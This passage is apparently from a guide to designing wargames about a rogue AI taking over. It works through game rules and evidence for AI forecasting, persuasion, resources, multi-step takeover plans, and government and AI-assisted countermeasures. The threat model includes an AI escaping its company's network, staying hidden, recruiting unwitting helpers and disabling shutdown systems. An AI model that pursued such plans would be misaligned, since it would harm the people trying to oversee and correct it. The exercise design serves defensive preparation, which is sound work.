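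Representing copies with extra players makes the AI team too varied and too small. A diplomat, a programmer and a general will notice one another's mistakes, while three copies of one model may all make the same mistake. A designer who wants to represent shared blind spots could recruit the whole team from one profession. The number of copies is easier to represent because it can be set on paper. In the running example, five players could each command 10,000 copies and choose one project per round. At *b* = 0.5, each project would get the effective labour of 100 copies, and the game master would use that figure to decide when the project finishes.

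The conference also discussed crowdsourcing the AI's moves. The AI's team posts the state of the game online and collects hundreds of suggestions for its next move, while the human team can only talk among themselves. This comes closer to the breadth of ideas that thousands of copies could produce, and it may turn up a plan that no one in the room would have thought of. An online audience could even play the AI itself.

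However, a crowd has no memory of its plans and no shared purpose. One group may suggest hiding while another suggests an attack, and combining the two could be worse than either plan. The opponents may also read the posts. Someone also has to choose among the suggestions, and at 20 seconds each, reading 300 takes an hour and 40 minutes, longer than many entire exercises. The organisers can avoid most of these problems by showing the crowd the scenario a week in advance, removing duplicates and giving the AI's team the best 20 ideas on cards. The cards won't fit every situation in play, but they are quick to use and stay secret.

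### Separate rooms and separate goals

Kokotajlo's rule of separate rooms suits copies that can't talk to each other, for example because they run on different companies' computers. The players in each room play one copy, or one group of copies that can communicate. If the players in one room delay an attack because their copy is under suspicion, those in the other may go ahead and expose both.

The rule captures the danger of acting without knowing what the others are doing, but exaggerates that danger. Two identical copies can ask themselves what they would do in the other's place and will often be right, which two people can't rely on. The game master can therefore give the players five minutes before they separate to write standing orders, such as "if we lose contact, do nothing for a month". The players in each room keep a written copy. The orders replace some of the mutual understanding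 that real copies would have from the start.

The rooms also shouldn't automatically stay separated until the end of the game. The Hugging Face incident showed that agents can make contact even when their developer intends to prevent it. A fair rule lets players in one room spend part of a round looking for the other rooms, with some chance of success and some chance that the human side notices. Once the rooms are in contact, the human side needs ways to interfere. According to Breaking Defense, organisers of a computer wargame can cut off messages between players to represent jamming, or send false ones to represent a hacked network. At a table, the game master can carry notes between the rooms and let a successful operation by the human side delay, read or forge a note.

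Copies may also develop different goals. In Kokotajlo's sketch, players who improve their AI risk creating a new one that doesn't share their goals. A designer can model this by having a player draw a secret card whenever a group of copies is trained separately. Most cards change nothing, but a few give the group a goal of its own, such as protecting the company that trained it. The human players can then try to bargain with that group, and the AI's team has to decide how closely to watch its own members.

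This rule is easy to overuse. People enjoy betraying each other in games, and a player with a secret goal will look for a chance to act on it. Players without one will waste time on suspicion. If the copies spend half of every round quarrelling, the humans may win undeservedly. At Hugging Face, most agents on the board cooperated quickly, even when this set back their own tasks. It is therefore better to start with copies that share a goal and to add a card only after an event that could plausibly have changed that goal, such as retraining by a different company. For AIs that different companies built independently, it is reasonable to assume separate goals from the first round.

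## Representing better judgement, including the power to take back a move

Fifty thousand copies can produce thousands of plans in a round, but the AI still has to choose among them. If its judgement is better than its opponents', it will more often pick a plan that works and reject one that would have exposed it. The people playing the AI will make ordinary human mistakes, so most rules for judgement either let them correct a mistake after seeing it or give them a better chance of success than their plan would normally have.

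### How an undo token works

Kokotajlo's role-playing sketch gives players an *undo token*, which lets them take back a move after seeing its result. Suppose the AI in the running example wants access to a server outside the company, and its players decide to ask a friendly engineer for it. The game master announces that the engineer has reported the request to the security team. The players hand in a token, the game master returns the story to the moment before they wrote to her, and they try something else. In the story, the AI considered writing to the engineer but dropped the idea because it foresaw that she would report the request, even though its players had not foreseen this.

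In Kokotajlo's version, the AI may start with no tokens, when its judgement is no better than a person's, and it gains one each time it improves itself. Players can also spend several tokens at once to go back further, which helps when a mistake takes a few moves to show.

A token doesn't mean that the AI can turn back time. Software can restore an earlier version of itself, but not of the world around it. If the AI has already written to the engineer, restoring last week's version erases the AI's memory of sending the message but leaves the message in her inbox. A token instead removes the message and lets the players keep what they learned.

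Software can repeat an attempt if it has a copy of the situation. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, companies that build AI forecasters do this with past events. They wipe the system's memory, give it a snapshot of old data and check how different instructions would have changed its prediction, as often as they like. *AI forecasting in 2026* does not accept such tests as proof that AI beats top forecasters, because information about what happened next often leaks into them. A computer game gives cleaner results. Researchers described in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* use Freeciv, a free strategy game, because they can load a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

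A wargame can treat such rehearsals separately from tokens. If the AI has an accurate copy of the software it wants to attack, the game master can let it practise as many times as its thinking time permits. It still needs a token for the engineer, because it has no copy of her to practise on.

### What a token is worth

Suppose that each plan the players think of has a 30% chance of working. With two tokens, they can try three plans. If the plans succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

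1 − 0.7³ = 0.657,

or about 66%.

A real AI would have to judge its plans before acting, and it would sometimes be wrong. Suppose its forecasts catch 70% of bad plans but also reject 20% of good ones. The AI considers three plans in turn and carries out the first that passes. If it rejects two, it has run out of time and must use the third unchecked. Out of 100 plans, 30 are good, and 24 of those pass. The other 70 are bad, and 21 of those pass too. The AI rejects the remaining 55, so its chance of success is

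0.24 + 0.55 × 0.24 + 0.55² × 0.30 = 0.463,

or about 46%. A designer who represents this AI with two tokens makes it almost 20 percentage points too successful.

Giving the players more take-back tokens makes the error worse. With nine tokens, they succeed 97% of the time. An AI that chooses among ten plans using the same imperfect forecasts succeeds only 53% of the time, because nearly half of the plans those forecasts rate as good are bad.

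An AI that can wait can also check the third plan, and do nothing if that one fails the check too. Tokens don't represent this option. The AI then succeeds 44% of the time, hardly less than before, but the chance that it carries out a plan that fails drops from 54% to 39%. For an AI that is trying to stay hidden, that drop is worth the slightly lower success rate.

Tokens are too generous because they give the AI's players perfect foresight, even of things that no amount of judgement could reveal. If a plan depends entirely on a dice roll with a 30% chance of success, perfect judgement would reveal only those odds, but players with two tokens can retry twice, which raises their chance to 66%. Tokens also expose secrets. Suppose the human team has set up a fake server as a trap. The AI's players can fall for it, use a token to take back the move, and then know which server is fake, although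 the AI had no evidence of a trap.

If people also play the human characters, they too learn from a move that is later taken back. Once the security chief's player has heard about the message to the engineer, she will find it hard to act as if it had never been sent. In such games, the AI's player and the game master should work out the move in private and announce only the final version.

### Making the token less generous

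The best fix is to split each ruling in two. The game master first says whether the plan is sound, given what the AI could know or infer, and the players may use a token at this point. Then the game master rolls for luck, and tokens cannot undo that roll. If a plan has a 60% chance of being sound and a sound plan succeeds 50% of the time, it works 30% of the time, as before. Two tokens raise the chance of finding a sound plan to 94%, but they raise the chance of success to only 47%, which is close to the result for the imperfect forecasts.

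The same principle applies to secrets. If a plan fails because of a trap the AI could not have suspected, the game master refuses the token and the trap works.

Some game masters will prefer to settle the whole move at once. They should at least redraw chance events after an undo, so that players can't exploit luck they have already seen. If a storm kept the security team at home the first time, the weather may be fine the second time. However, redrawing gives unlucky players another roll, and they may repeat the same move until it works. The rules can forbid repeating a move, but players can still get a new roll by changing their plan, so this is the weaker fix.

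Players can also ask for the odds before they act, which makes tokens unnecessary. They describe three plans, and the game master estimates each one's chance of success. If the chances are 10%, 30% and 50%, players who can't tell the plans apart will succeed 30% of the time, while players who hear the odds will succeed 50% of the time. The game master has to base the odds on what the AI knows, because giving a promising plan a 5% chance would reveal a hidden trap. To represent imperfect forecasts, the game master can secretly decide whether a plan is sound and roll a ten-sided die, then warn players about a bad plan on a roll of one to seven and about a good plan on a one or a two.

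With *retroactive preparation*, the failed move stands, but the AI's player may add something the AI did earlier. When the engineer reports the request, the player might say the AI had already told the security team to expect such requests during routine maintenance. The game master checks that the AI had the time and access to do this, and that the added action doesn't contradict anything the other players have seen. Role-playing games about heists use similar flashbacks to make the thieves seem better prepared than their players are.

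This rule leaves the humans' actions unchanged, but hindsight makes it easy for the AI's player to prepare for everything. A designer can limit these preparations by having the player set aside some copies at the start of each round, say 5,000 of the 50,000, for preparations to be named later. Each flashback uses up some of them, and the player gives up whatever those copies could otherwise have done.

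### Better information and stronger players

A player with better information will often seem to have better judgement. Breaking Defense suggests that organisers of a computer wargame give each player a separate screen and control how much information appears there, how quickly and how accurately. Delaying the human team's information mostly represents the AI's greater speed. To represent better judgement, the game master could give the AI's player accurate reports and make a fifth of the human team's reports wrong, as if the AI were better at telling good evidence from bad.

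Much of strategy is predicting opponents, so the rules could also give the AI's player some knowledge of the human team's plans. Letting the player read the team's orders before giving any is probably too strong. Isaksen, Togelius and colleagues (2016) remark in *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide* that a superintelligence might find people as hard to predict in detail as people find much simpler organisms. A fairer rule would reveal only a general intention, such as "the president wants to avoid a public shutdown", and leave the AI's player to work out what she will do. A weak player may still use the information poorly.

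Kokotajlo's *StarCraft* proposal avoids this problem by bringing in a better player. It can also represent a series of AIs that build their own successors, because the new player can construct another supercomputer and summon someone better still. The series ends with the best player available. Organisers can widen the gap with a handicap. Isaksen and colleagues mention handicaps in Go and golf, which let an expert and a novice play on fairly equal terms. A wargame would instead handicap the weaker side, for example by giving it fewer staff. That makes the AI more likely to win, but its plans still come from the person playing it.

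### Using Elo odds

Predicting what a better strategist will do is much harder than predicting who will win. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its programmers couldn't predict its exact moves, but Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* notes that they could predict the consequences better than the moves themselves. A game master can likewise give the AI a good chance of winning without knowing what it would do.

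The Elo system, which chess players use for ratings, provides such odds. If the AI's rating is *D* points higher than its opponent's, its expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

Under the Elo rule, an AI rated 200 points above its opponent wins 76% of the time, and one rated 400 points above wins 91%. (In chess, these figures are expected scores, which count a draw as half a win.) The rule suits contested moves, in which one side has to outwit the other, such as hiding from investigators or winning a negotiation. It doesn't suit tasks without an opponent, such as building a factory.

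Chess players start from nearly equal positions, but an AI with 100 investigators looking for it starts at a disadvantage. The game master can first estimate the AI's chance of success if both sides had equal judgement, then multiply the odds by 10^(*D*/400), where *D* is the rating gap. If an equally good strategist would have a 10% chance, a 200-point gap raises it to 26% and a 400-point gap to 53%.

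This puts forecasts and tokens on one scale. The table uses the earlier example of three plans that each have a 30% chance. The Elo gaps are rounded, and all the forecast qualities are illustrative.

| Quality of the AI's forecasts | Bad plans caught | Good plans rejected | Success | Equivalent Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0 |
| Weak | 50% | 30% | 36% | 50 |
| Moderate | 70% | 20% | 46% | 120 |
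| Strong | 90% | 10% | 58% | 200 |
| Perfect, or two undo tokens | 100% | 0% | 66% | 260 |

The number of points the tokens are worth depends on how likely the plans are to succeed. If each plan had a 50% chance, two tokens would raise the chance of success to 88% and be worth about 340 points.

Elo odds require the designer to assume a rating gap, because no one can measure the AI's rating outside games like chess. It is therefore sensible to play the exercise with at least two gaps, such as 200 and 400 points.

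The odds also don't explain how the AI succeeded. If the dice show that the AI fooled the investigators, someone in the room has to make up how, and will make up something a person could have thought of. Tokens and odds help players choose among their own plans, better information helps them improve those plans, and a stronger player adds only the ideas that player can think of. None of these rules supplies a strategy that nobody in the room can conceive. An Elo roll can give the AI the victory that such a strategy would have won. This may be enough for ministers practising their response to a successful attack, but it is almost useless to people who want to find the attack and block it.

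### How well AI can forecast

The table's forecast qualities are guesses unless they have some connection to what AI can do. The closest evidence comes from forecasting competitions, where AI systems and people estimate the probabilities of future real-world events.

In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched a benchmark called FutureEval and projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best AI systems trailed a team of professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 points in the summer. The last difference is far too small to be statistically significant, though individual professionals still took the first four places.

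In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The comparison is uncertain because the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, and the institute extrapolates from those. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark compares AI systems that keep improving with a fixed record of human performance. The institute lists this among its caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

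Some of the questions also come with a price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that, after allowing for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten the price they were given. A forecaster could do very well on these questions by copying the price.

Across these results, the best AI systems are roughly level with very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. To screen a plan, though, the AI has to make a conditional forecast. It must predict whether the engineer will report the message *if* it writes to her, and whether the message would be the cause. Astral Codex Ten reports that when researchers tested such forecasts about a year ago, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top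 superforecasters. Until better tests exist, a game that begins in the present should give the AI no tokens and no Elo advantage for its judgement.

How far AI could eventually surpass people at forecasting is an open question. If most of what the best people fail to predict is due to chance, even a superintelligence will forecast only slightly better than they do. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives AI about a 70% chance of going far beyond top humans. On its rough scale, an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. Two of its comparisons with past improvements suggest that AI might level off at 56 or 65. These scores aren't Elo ratings, so they don't belong in the formula above. The estimates are very rough, but they suggest that AI could go well past the best people and still fall far short of the perfect foresight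 that a token implies.

In the running example, the AI could therefore start without an advantage, get the table's moderate forecasts at 24 months of progress and its strong forecasts at 48, and never get the perfect ones.

Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. A game master who gives the players odds can therefore limit how far ahead those odds extend, based on how good each player's judgement is meant to be. An AI with a superforecaster's judgement would get useful odds for results up to about three rounds ahead, while an ordinary person's odds would stop before the end of the current round. The game master would give no odds for anything later.

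Before adding any of this, the designer should check that the AI's speed doesn't already account for it. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a skilled forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues that AI's judgement is generally worse than people's, and that its advantage is doing research in half an hour that would take him a week. In a game where the AI already has a speed ratio of 20, part of its forecasting skill comes from having more time to read.

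More copies don't reliably improve judgement. Wilson combined all 274 AI systems in the summer tournament into one team, which finished 12 points behind the professionals, much worse than the team of ten. A designer shouldn't give the AI better forecasts just because it has more copies.

### How well AI can persuade

Persuasion tests a narrower kind of judgement, about what to say to a particular person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human experts in almost 19,000 text conversations. In most, the persuader argued for a position on a British policy issue, and participants rated their agreement before and after. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points more than a neutral chat did. AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters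 had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000.

Coaching did not significantly improve debaters' performance, even though they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written in their place. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, where each person could give up to a pound, AI raised 21 pence more per person than a neutral chat did, while professional canvassers raised less than seven pence more.

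The AI's advantage in the policy debates seems to come mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion well across people and AI, whether or not the claims were accurate.

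The game master should therefore treat a long written exchange differently from a meeting. In writing, the AI can bury an official in arguments. In a meeting where it has to speak at a human pace, the evidence supports making it as persuasive as a champion debater, but no more. (All the conversations were in text, so applying the result to speech is a guess.)

The experiments also suggest roughly how large the bonus should be. Of the participants who initially opposed the persuader's position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. By the odds rule above, this is an Elo gap of about 100 to 190 points. A 400-point gap would assume a far more persuasive AI than the one tested. Even 100 points may be too large when the target is a president, because the participants were volunteers chatting with a stranger, with no advisers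 to argue the other side and little to lose by changing their minds.

Persuasion also wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In an exercise with three-month rounds, an official whom the AI wins over in round one should be close to her old opinion by round four, unless the AI keeps talking to her or she has already signed the order the AI wanted.

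## Setting limits on the AI and giving people their own AI systems

An AI that talks an official into signing an order still needs people, machines and money to carry it out. If an exercise doesn't track these, players can get almost anything by announcing it. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, by a game designer, describes this problem in a playtest of The Endgame. About 40 people played AI companies, governments, investors and an AI over three rounds. A company could release a new model, or China could launch cyberattacks, just by saying so. Players couldn't tell whether the game master would let them build a chip plant in Texas as one action, or what else they could do in the same turn. The designer would have large actions use up resources from five stocks: chip fabrication, infrastructure, computing power, talent and capital.

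The list is slightly different for a rogue AI, which has its own talent but must get into other people's systems without attracting attention.

Chips and electricity limit the number of copies. If the AI in the running example escapes and finds only 1% of its company's computing power elsewhere, it can run 500 copies at the same speed. Money can buy more computing power, after a delay that depends on the amount. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates almost no delay for companies that rent up to about $30 million worth of chips, because cloud providers take reservations at a few days' notice. Above that, companies usually have to buy the chips, and eventually build somewhere to put them.

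The game master can limit the AI's access by keeping a list of the systems it can use and treating each addition as a contested move. A separate score should track how much attention the AI attracts. For example, the score could start at 0 and rise by one point for each human helper, large purchase or failed attack. At 5 points the human players learn that something is wrong, and at 10 they learn that an AI is behind it, so an AI at 7 points can still let China take the blame. These thresholds should be separate because, as Smith and colleagues found in Robot Insurgency, the response to an attack depends heavily on who seems to be responsible.

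### How long physical work takes

About 635 chip plants built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days to go from the start of construction to production (VerWey 2021, *No Permits, No Fabs*). The average was 584 days in Japan, while in the United States it rose to 918 days in the 2010s. These figures exclude the time before construction. Epoch AI estimates that a new cutting-edge plant takes four to five years in total.

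Epoch AI also supplies the estimates for buying chips and building ordinary data centres. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of one to 3.6 years for sites that draw a gigawatt of power, and the one-year figure is a projection by xAI. The table converts these durations into the running example's three-month rounds.

| Project | Usual time | Fast case | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
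| Buying tens of thousands of chips | About 6 months | – | 2 |
| Building a data centre | 1–2 years | 122 days | 4–8, or 2 at best |
| Building a one-gigawatt data centre | Up to 3.6 years | 1 year | 4–15 |
| Building a chip plant, without permits | 682 days | 584 days | 7–8 |
| Testing a drug in people | 6–8 years | 9 months | 24–32, or 3 at best |
| Deploying a million robots | 13 years | – | 52 |

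The usual time for drug testing is a rule of thumb, and the fast case is Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine. Moderna settled on the vaccine's design within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators authorised it only in December, nine months after the first volunteer received a dose. Designing it instantly would have saved at most two days. The robot figure comes from Amazon, which bought a maker of warehouse robots in 2012 and announced its millionth robot in 2025. An AI determined to take over the world could presumably go faster than Amazon did, but those 13 years are a useful check on the plans of a player who wants a robot army by the end of the round.

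A finished data center may also stand idle while it waits for power. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, reports that the shell takes 18 to 24 months to build in most American markets, while the average wait for power is four years. An AI's player who spends everything on chips could therefore be unable to power them.

### Whether a clever AI could get round the limits

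People who expect intelligence to overcome these limits can reply that the AI doesn't need to build anything. It can rent chips that already exist, hire engineers who believe they work for an ordinary company, or persuade a minister to waive a permit. Much of the time projects usually take is also due to habit. xAI built its first Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 chips, in the 122 days shown in the table, and a better planner might find ways to save time that xAI missed.

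But some delays are unrelated to planning. The equipment for upgrading a chip plant comes largely from one company, ASML, and takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. Epoch AI expects a project's lead time to grow by roughly a year with each tenfold increase in computing power. It doubts that early permits, huge upfront spending and automated construction would shorten the wait enough to prevent a slowdown. It also says there is little evidence on how much time extra spending can save.

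The game master can therefore divide each duration into time spent waiting for permission and time spent on physical work. According to Semiconductor Digest, building a chip plant in the United States takes 38 months, including permits and design, while one very large plant in Taiwan took about 20. An AI that is good at persuading American officials might remove much of that difference, but physical work, such as letting concrete dry, would still take time.

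Renting and hiring carry a different risk, because any supplier or employee might notice what the AI is doing. A fair rule lets the AI's player shorten a project by naming who will do the work and spending money, giving up access or accepting more exposure. A player who says only that "the AI finds a way" gets no reduction. If designers disagree about how much time shortcuts can save, they can use the fastest documented case as the minimum time in one game and half of it in another. If the AI wins only in the second game, the result depends on the untested assumption that projects can go that fast.

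Some defences are also hard for a smarter AI to get past. If restarting a power station requires someone to turn a switch by hand, the AI cannot do it through software, although it may still persuade a person to turn the switch. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that defences strong enough to stop a hostile superintelligence would also stop a criminal or a rogue state using an obedient one. These defences are therefore worth including in a game even if the players doubt that an AI would rebel.

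### Skill against material in chess

Chess offers a rare measurement of how far skill can make up for missing resources. In a game at odds, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. According to *Search-contempt* (2025), even the best engines could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 at piece odds before 2023, although they had long been unbeatable on equal terms. The Leela Chess Zero project then trained versions of its engine specifically for odds games. In May 2025, McShane reported in *Man and machine* that one of them beat Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, 14–2 in fast games despite starting each game without a knight.

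Larger handicaps sometimes weren't enough either. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which the engine started without its queen and its opponents started without only a knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus a second per move. Only grandmaster Jeffery Xiong came out ahead, winning 20–14.

People do much better when they have time to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 slow games in which the engine played without a rook. The engine won 18, drew eight and lost five against players with an average rating of 2166. The project estimates that a player rated about 2400 would score 50% against it. In fast games at the same odds, the engine performed at a rating of about 2900 against some of the world's best players.

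The fast games gave each player three minutes plus two seconds per move, and the slow ones 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Over 60 moves, that is five minutes in a fast game and two hours in a slow one, or 24 times as long. The engine played quickly in both, so the extra time was worth 500 to 600 rating points to the humans. The project's break-even ratings for slow games at knight and rook odds differ by only about 200 points. This is a reason for designers to take a speed ratio of 20 at least as seriously as a moderate shortage of resources.

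The engine's success depends on using information about how its opponents play. According to Lichess, the website where it plays, it tries to exploit human habits instead of looking for the best move against the strongest defence. For example, it avoids exchanging pieces even when this objectively worsens its position. When starting without a queen, earlier versions played best if they examined only about 800 positions per move. More search probably made them play worse because it evaluated moves against perfect defence, and against perfect defence the game was already lost.

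An AI attempting a takeover would have fewer chances to learn than the odds engines, which had played over a million games by December 2025, all with the same rules and every piece in view. It would not know where all its opponents' defences were, and could not practise against the US government a million times. Its opponents could also change the rules, call for help or turn off its computer, which Nakamura could not do.

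The handicaps in chess are small as well. By textbook piece values, a side without a rook has 34 points to its opponent's 39. The Leela project considers these values misleading at the start of a game, but they give an idea of the scale. An AI on a few stolen servers might have a thousandth of its opponents' resources. At some point a handicap becomes too large for skill to overcome. In chess, for example, a player with only a king cannot checkmate.

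In other ways, chess may understate what intelligence can do. A real AI might bribe an employee or find an unknown flaw in software, while a chess engine can't recruit an opponent's bishop or discover a new way for a pawn to move. The chess results show that a large advantage in skill can overcome a moderate disadvantage in resources, but not how much skill would make up for a given disadvantage in a wargame.

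### Plans with several contested steps

A takeover would usually require several successes in a row. Suppose the AI has to escape from its company's network, obtain money, rent chips, recruit helpers and disable the systems that could shut it down. Each step is a contested move. Under the Elo rule, the AI wins each one 91% of the time with a 400-point advantage and 76% of the time with 200 points. If the steps are independent and all five have to succeed, its chances are

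0.91⁵ = 0.62 and 0.76⁵ = 0.25.

An AI that looks almost certain to win any single contest therefore fails more than a third of the time with the larger advantage and three-quarters of the time with the smaller one.

This changes if the AI can try again. Let *p* be the chance of winning a step and *d* the chance that a failed attempt exposes the whole plan. With one retry allowed, the chance of completing the step is

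*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*p*.

With a retry, the AI can succeed at a step on its first attempt, or fail, stay hidden and succeed on its second. Unlike an undo token, a retry leaves the failed attempt in the story, where someone can find it. The table applies this rule to all five steps. In the last row, the defenders also have a 10% chance at each step of catching the AI after it succeeds but in time to stop the plan.

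| Rule | 91% per step | 76% per step |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | 62% | 25% |
| One retry per step, no detection | 96% | 74% |
| One retry, half of failures expose the plan | 78% | 45% |
| The same, plus a 10% risk after each success | 46% | 26% |

With retries and no detection, even the weaker AI usually wins. With both kinds of detection, the weaker AI does only as well as it did without retries, and the stronger AI does worse than it did without them. Human players who can't match the AI's judgement may therefore gain more from better monitoring than from trying to win each contest.

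The game master can also change the odds by accident. If each step has a 91% chance of success, requiring ten steps instead of five lowers the AI's overall chance from 62% to 39%. A sceptical game master who keeps asking "and how does it do that?" can make any plan fail this way. It helps to divide the plan into steps before rolling any dice, and to count only the points where someone could stop the AI. The AI's player should be free to look for a plan with fewer of these points, as a good strategist would.

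Steps may also depend on one another. If a single security chief who trusts the AI controls four of the five steps, success at the first makes success at the others much more likely. At the extreme, if one roll decides all five, the weaker AI succeeds 76% of the time instead of 25%. The game master should roll once for steps that depend on the same person or the same flaw, and separately for each of the others.

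### What governments could do about a rogue AI

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) considers the worst case, in which an AI has spread, or is about to spread, around the world and threatens a catastrophe. It examines three responses that the United States could conceivably carry out alone, at short notice and with global effect.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Even then, a building with metal walls and no windows would weaken the pulse tenfold, and data centres might have similar protection. The power grid is more exposed, so people could suffer more than the AI. Other nuclear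 powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

Another response is to shut down the internet, for example by disabling the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run them, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Most lookups would probably fail after a day, once stored copies of the addresses had expired. But an AI could still connect to other computers by using their numerical addresses directly.

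The government could also try to make the largest network providers stop routing traffic, but many of them are outside the United States. Physically disconnecting the ten to 20 busiest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables would disrupt most traffic. Some connections would remain, because there are over 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private networks. Any shutdown would badly damage finance, public safety and other services. It would also only contain the AI, so people would still have to find and remove the copies without using the internet.

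A wargame can represent this by applying the separate-rooms rule to the humans too, so that the president, the companies and the foreign governments lose contact with one another, as the AI's copies do. If the AI has prepared standing orders and the humans haven't, the shutdown may hurt the humans more.

The last option Vermeer discusses is to release other AI tools against the rogue AI. He describes "digital vermin", which would spread through computers and use up the processing power the AI needs, and a "hunter/killer AI", which would find and delete its copies. He considers these tools more likely to work than the other options, but they are highly speculative and could also get out of control. In a layered defence, the tools could attack first, an internet shutdown could then stop the AI from spreading again, and the nuclear option would remain a last resort.

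Organisers should offer players more than these three choices. Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre or isolating a network, because he was looking for global effects. He also left out deterring or persuading the AI. He argues that countries that plan together before a crisis could respond quickly in many places at once, with less damage. An exercise can test this by letting players spend money and political support on shutdown agreements in the early rounds, before they seem necessary.

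### People with AI systems of their own

By the time a rogue AI is capable enough to attempt a takeover, its opponents will probably have capable AI systems too. The relevant gap in judgement is then between the rogue AI and people with AI help. If the rogue AI is 400 Elo points better than unaided people, and their own AI systems close 200 points of that gap, its chance of completing the five-step plan without retries falls from 62% to 25%. The 200-point figure is illustrative, but leaving out the defenders' systems also assumes a figure, which is zero.

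AI help may be especially useful against an opponent that relies on human weaknesses. A commenter in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), a chess forum thread, suggested that the tricks Leela uses in odds games work very well against people but probably less well against other engines. Nakamura would be much harder for Leela to beat if he had an ordinary chess engine to help him as well as an extra rook.

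The designer should vary the defenders' share of computing power, how far their AI systems lag behind the rogue AI, and whether they can trust those systems. Vermeer thinks computing power could be the defenders' main advantage, because a rogue AI has to gather it from scattered devices, while the defenders can use whole data centres. Suppose the rogue AI has 50,000 copies and the defenders have 500,000. With diminishing returns at *b* = 0.5, the defenders have ten times as many copies but get only about three times as much done on a single project.

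The defenders also have more to protect. If they spread their copies over 500 important systems, each system gets 1,000 copies, with the effective labour of 32. The rogue AI can put all 50,000 of its copies on one target, with the effective labour of 224, which is seven times what the defenders have there. The defenders can partly offset this by sharing every repair with all 500 systems at once. A good exercise lets the defenders choose between guarding everything and concentrating on the few systems that the rogue AI can't do without.

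The same lag matters much more in the accelerating version of the running example than in the compute-limited one. Suppose the defenders' systems are always one three-month round behind. In the compute-limited version, the rogue AI has made 24 months of progress by the end of the year and the defenders' systems have made 18. Both can handle projects of between a week and a month. In the accelerating version, the rogue AI has made 90 months of progress and the defenders' systems have made 42. The rogue AI far surpasses every human researcher, while the defenders' systems can't yet be relied on for year-long projects. A designer who specifies the lag only in months of progress would miss this difference, because a constant six-month gap assumes that the defenders accelerate as well.

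Trust is harder to represent because the players shouldn't know whether the defenders' AI is loyal. The game master can decide this by drawing a card before the game begins. One card should cover all 500,000 copies, since copies of one model are likely to share its faults. The chance of disloyalty should be higher if the defenders use the same model as the rogue AI, since the two may cooperate as readily as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did.

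The players can then pay to test their AI. Suppose one card in five is disloyal, and a test exposes 70% of disloyal systems without ever accusing a loyal one. A system that passes still has a 7% chance of being disloyal, and the players have to decide whether to let it into the power grid's controls. They can require a person to approve each action, but this slows their AI down. Vermeer sees the same conflict in his hunter/killer AI, since the restrictions that keep it under control may leave it unable to beat an unrestricted opponent. He suggests that a large advantage in computing power might make up for the restrictions.

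Trying two settings for each of the three variables would take eight games, and more if games are repeated to allow for luck. Organisers with less time can play one game with ten times the rogue AI's computing power, a one-round lag and a loyal system, then play three more, changing a different setting in each. The human players still shouldn't know which card is in play. If they leave a loyal system switched off because they can't be sure it is loyal, they face the rogue AI without help.

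## Deciding who plays the AI and who rules on its moves

Organisers can hold every number constant for the rogue AI and its opponents and still get very different games, depending on who decides what the AI attempts and who decides whether those attempts succeed.

### Who takes the AI's seat

| Who plays the AI | Speed | Inventiveness | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No player | Whatever the script specifies | None during play | The designers' expectations |
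| One person | Human, so the rules have to add the rest | One person's ideas | That person's view of AI |
| Team of experts | Slower than one person, because they have to agree | The widest range of human ideas | The habits of their professions |
| Game master | Human, with little time left for planning | Usually low | Sympathy for their own plans |
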